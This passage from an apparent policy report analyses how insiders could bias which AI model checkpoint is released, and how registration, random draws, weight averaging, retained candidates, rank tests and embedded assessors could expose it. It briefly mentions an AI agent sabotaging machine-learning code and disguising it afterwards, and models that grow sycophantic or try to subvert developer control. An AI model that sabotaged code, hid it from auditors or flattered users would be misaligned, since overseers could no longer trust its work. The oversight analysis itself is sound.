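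Some rules also predictably favour a trait. In Olmo 3, sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning. An insider who wanted a flattering model could propose in advance that the team release the latest checkpoint within the tolerance, and colleagues would probably not find the proposal suspicious.

The team may also find that its rule does not work, as the developers of Agaram 2.5B did. They waived one item, but readers could see this because the rule had been fixed in advance. Someone still has to check for such departures, and medical journals often failed to act when researchers departed from their registered outcomes.

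Chou and colleagues doubt that pre-registration suits products that a company updates constantly, because objectives change and the outcomes the company measures may also change in ways that are hard to foresee. They recommend keeping dated versions of the model instead. If a customer disputes a decision, a court can then examine the model that made it, and the company cannot build a more convenient one later. This works well for disputes over decisions such as a refused loan, but it does little against biased selection at release, because the dated version on file would be the biased one.

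Their doubt applies less to a single release than to a product's whole life. Even a team that changes its objectives every few months can fix the rule for its next release a week before the final tests. Earlier decisions in the pipeline are harder to cover, because a formal plan for each would slow the work. A developer might reasonably register the final choice and only log the earlier ones.

Registration also helps reviewers when AI agents carry out the search, because comparing the final model with a one-page plan is easier than reading everything the agent wrote. Chou and colleagues cite studies in which auditors had only modest success spotting sabotaged machine-learning code, and they suggest that an agent might even disguise its code afterwards.

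### Drawing lots among tied candidates

If ten candidates tie, the team can number them and draw one at random. No one's preference then affects the result, and the expected rate of company recommendations in the hypothetical release returns to 50%. The drawn model may score below the best candidate, but only within the tolerance that defines a tie. Part of that gap may not reflect a real loss in quality, since the best validation score was a poor guide to the best model in the medical imaging experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues.

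The team needs a proper statistical test to decide which checkpoints enter the draw. The two inferior models in those experiments did not look extreme, and Lockfisch and colleagues think people would probably have overlooked them without formal testing.

An insider who dislikes the first result could find a technical reason to repeat the draw, then keep whichever of the two drawn models names the company more often. The expected maximum of two draws is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 1.1 points. A third draw would raise the gain to 1.7 points. To prevent this, the team can publish the numbered list first and use a digit from a public lottery held the next day.

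The list of candidates is harder to protect than the draw. An insider who narrows the list to the three most company-friendly candidates gains 2.1 points even if the draw is fair. A draw also cannot correct a trait that comes with better scores, because the tied models as a group will then tend to have that trait.

### Averaging them instead

A draw removes the insider's influence but still leaves users with the traits of one particular candidate. Averaging the weights of all the tied candidates can reduce those traits as well. If a trait changes roughly in a straight line as the weights move, the trait of the average is the average of the traits. Its standard deviation across repeated releases is then

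σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where n is the number of models averaged, σ is the standard deviation for one model and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For ten unrelated candidates and σ = 2 points, this comes to 0.6 points. With ρ = 0.5 it is still 1.5 points, because averaging cannot remove what the candidates have in common.

Averaging generally works only for models trained from the same earlier checkpoint, like the two midtraining runs of Olmo 3. The averaged model is also a new candidate that the team has to test, and it may be worse than the models that went into it.

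Someone must also decide which candidates to average. In the hypothetical release, an insider who included only the five most company-friendly candidates of the ten would gain 1.5 points, and including only the top two would gain 2.5. Unequal weights offer even finer control, as the blend in PAN 2 showed. Averaging therefore limits an insider only if a rule set in advance requires including every tied candidate with equal weight, or names the exceptions.

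### Dividing the decision

A developer can also have one person shortlist checkpoints and another choose from the shortlist. This protects less than it seems to, because if three of ten checkpoints are shortlisted, an insider in either role can still secure more than half of the possible gain.

The division is more useful if the decider cannot measure the trait. The team can replace the models' names with codes and share the test scores without giving access to the weights. Vibe tests make this difficult because anyone who talks to the models can slip in questions about products. A few questions reveal little, though. With 100 questions for each of three coded models, the decider's measurements would have a correlation of 0.37 with the true rates, and the expected gain would be about 0.6 points. Colleagues might also notice what the decider was asking if the questions were logged.

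Hiding the models' identities behind codes does not restrain the person who draws up the shortlist, because that person usually has to work with the models directly. The simplest remedy is to remove this discretion by sending forward every candidate that meets the registered threshold. In a small team, one person may train, test and recommend the models, so these duties cannot be divided among different people.

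### What signatures and proofs of training confirm

Companies already use checksums and digital signatures to confirm that a model is the one they approved. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the string. A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. Together they reveal whether anyone edited or swapped the model after approval. They also help outside auditors detect a developer that submits one model for testing and gives users another.

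A proof of training covers an earlier step by showing that the weights could have come from the stated training. The developer records the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of a run, and a verifier repeats parts of it to see whether the results match. If the data must stay secret, a cryptographic proof can replace the rerun.

All ten tied candidates in the hypothetical release came from real training runs, so the developer could produce a valid proof for each of them, including the insider's favourite. Signing that file would confirm only that the company meant to release it, which would be true even though the insider had persuaded the company to do so.

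Proofs of training can also fail to detect manipulated training data. Chou and colleagues note that the developer supplies the data set, the details of the run and the model, so it can manipulate the audit by engineering the training data. They cite *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper by Luck and colleagues on gaps in cryptographic certification, for this point. If the developer did this, a verifier would confirm an accurate account of training on doctored data.

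For selection, a bigger problem is that a proof covers only the runs the developer submits and cannot show that there were no others. If an insider tried 30 seeds and reported three, all three proofs would be sound. The company could compare the computing time in its logs with the time the reported runs needed, and a large gap would suggest that runs were missing. But averaging weights takes so little computing that unreported averages would hardly show up in this comparison.

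### Keeping the candidates that lost

Rejected candidates are the best evidence of what else the developer could have released. Storing them costs little compared with training them. A model the size of A.X K2 takes up about 1.4 terabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, so ten candidates would need about 14 terabytes.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends that organisations keep a varied set of near-equivalent models to withstand attacks and make results reproducible. It warns against publishing the whole set, because each model reveals slightly different things about the training data, and an outsider with many models can learn more about private records than an outsider with one. It suggests disclosing a few representative models instead. However, whoever picks the representatives could leave out the models that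 would expose a biased choice, so it would be safer to keep them all and let an auditor test them on the company's own computers.

Software can make such comparisons routine, at least for small models. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, built a tool that measures the whole set of near-equivalent models produced by AutoML programs, which train and compare many models automatically. They say that no existing AutoML program warns users about X-hacking, which is picking a model for its convenient explanation. On 28 data sets, AutoGluon produced larger sets of models with stable explanations. H2O produced smaller sets, but their predictions and explanations differed much more, which left its users more exposed to X-hacking. A developer that reported only how many candidates it had would therefore tell an auditor little about how much freedom it had in choosing.

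An insider could evade a rule that requires filing candidate models by discarding some before anyone files them. A rule that covers only "finalists" makes this easier, because the insider may help decide which models become finalists. A better rule would require keeping every version scored on the release tests, with the testing software automatically saving and signing a copy. This rule would still miss models that the insider tested privately and never put through the release tests.

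### Ranking the released model against the others

Once the candidates exist side by side, an auditor can give all of them the same questions and rank them by a trait. If the choice had nothing to do with the trait, the released model is equally likely to hold any rank. With N candidates, the chance that it ranks first in k releases running is

P = (1/N)^k.

For ten candidates this is 1/10 after a single release, which proves nothing. After four releases it is 1/10,000.

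Few insiders would manage to release the top candidate every time, so the auditor can add up the ranks instead. Four ranks between 1 and 10 can combine in 10,000 equally likely ways. For a total s of up to 13, the number of combinations that add up to s or less is

s(s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3)/24.

If the released models ranked first, second, first and third, their ranks would total 7. Only 35 of the 10,000 possible combinations total 7 or less, so the probability of such a result by chance is 0.35%. The probability of a total of 12 or less is 4.95%, just under the usual 5% threshold. An insider who always got one of the top three models released would total at most 12 after four releases, so the test would flag that person, provided that the auditor and the insider ranked the models in the same order.

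An insider who knew about the test could hold back. The best way to stay above a total of 12 over four releases is to sometimes take the top candidate and sometimes a much lower one. In the hypothetical release, this yields at most about 1.5 points per release on average, half of what the insider could gain otherwise, so the test could reduce the damage even if it never caught anyone.

The auditor would need 20,000 answers per release to test ten candidates on 2,000 questions each. Errors in the auditor's measurements make a biased choice harder to detect, but they do not produce extra false alarms if the errors are unrelated to which model the team released.

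#### Why the auditor must name the trait first

The calculation changes if the auditor searches many traits for a suspicious one. Across 50 traits, the released model would rank first among ten candidates on about five by chance. If the traits are unrelated, the probability that it ranks first on at least one is 99.5%. An insider may also want less of a trait, and if the auditor counts last places too, the expected number rises to about ten.

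The auditor should write down the suspected trait before ranking any checkpoints. The suspicion could be based on who the company's investors and large customers are, or on which shares its staff have declared. The auditor can instead name a short list of traits, but each must then meet a stricter threshold. With ten traits, the threshold is 0.5% instead of 5%, so a trait's ranks over four releases may total no more than 7 rather than 12.

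Alternatively, the auditor can use one release to find suspect traits and later releases to test them. Of the five traits that rank first by chance, an average of only 0.5 would rank first again at the next release.

#### When an honest team fails the test

A high rank shows that the choice correlated with the trait, which can happen without any hidden motive. If sycophancy rises during training, a team that always releases its latest checkpoint will tend to release the most sycophantic one, and would then fail the test four times in a row while following a sensible rule. The auditor has to check whether the stated rule explains the pattern, for example by applying it to the kept candidates and seeing which model it picks. If it picks the released model every time, the auditor still has to find out who proposed the rule and what they knew.

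Related candidates can also distort the odds. Suppose that eight of the ten are neighbouring checkpoints from one run, with almost identical traits, and the other two come from separate runs. Each of the three runs is then about equally likely to contain the top candidate. If the team released one of the two from separate runs, its chance of ranking first was about 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 10, and the chance of four such results in a row was about 1 in 81. An auditor who treated the ten as independent would calculate 1 in 10,000 and greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

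### What outside assessors can examine

Until recently, outsiders could not have run such a comparison at a leading developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that external evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, objected that this misses dangers arising inside the company and tells evaluators too little about the company's procedures. The objection also applies to checkpoint selection, because evaluators who see only the final checkpoint cannot tell what the team rejected.

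#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

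METR had worked under tighter terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions.

The new arrangement could in principle include the choice among candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. METR's November assessment examined a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the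 redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Redaction would be less of an obstacle to publishing a rank test, because the main result fits in a sentence. For example, METR could report that the released model ranked first of ten on a named trait in four successive releases. Anthropic might object to revealing how many candidates it trains, but METR could leave out that number and report only the probability of getting that result by chance.

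Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. An assessor in that position may hesitate to accuse a senior employee of lying about a technical choice. Amodei had cited bank regulators, who place supervisors inside banks, as a precedent. But JPMorgan's regulator had notice of the 2012 model change and did not question it, so access is of limited use unless the assessor thinks to ask why the company chose one model over another.

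#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors may, depending on the assessment, receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and talk to the researchers responsible.

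That could be enough for a rank test, but none of the assessors' assignments includes how OpenAI chooses among release candidates. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample relevant checkpoints from it. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

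Apollo and METR come closest to exposing a biased choice, because they can examine several checkpoints. If METR found that a trait varied widely within the run, it would learn how much someone could change that trait by choosing among those checkpoints. It would still need to know which checkpoints OpenAI considered for release and why OpenAI rejected all but one.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and that it may not publish results about internal-only models. Rejected candidates are normally internal-only. If Transluce compared a released model with the rejected candidates, it could give the result to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but apparently not to the public.

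The assessors also have limited access to conversations among staff, which provided much of the evidence at JPMorgan. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

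If an employee without that approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had noticed a colleague running private tests on the candidates could not discuss it in depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
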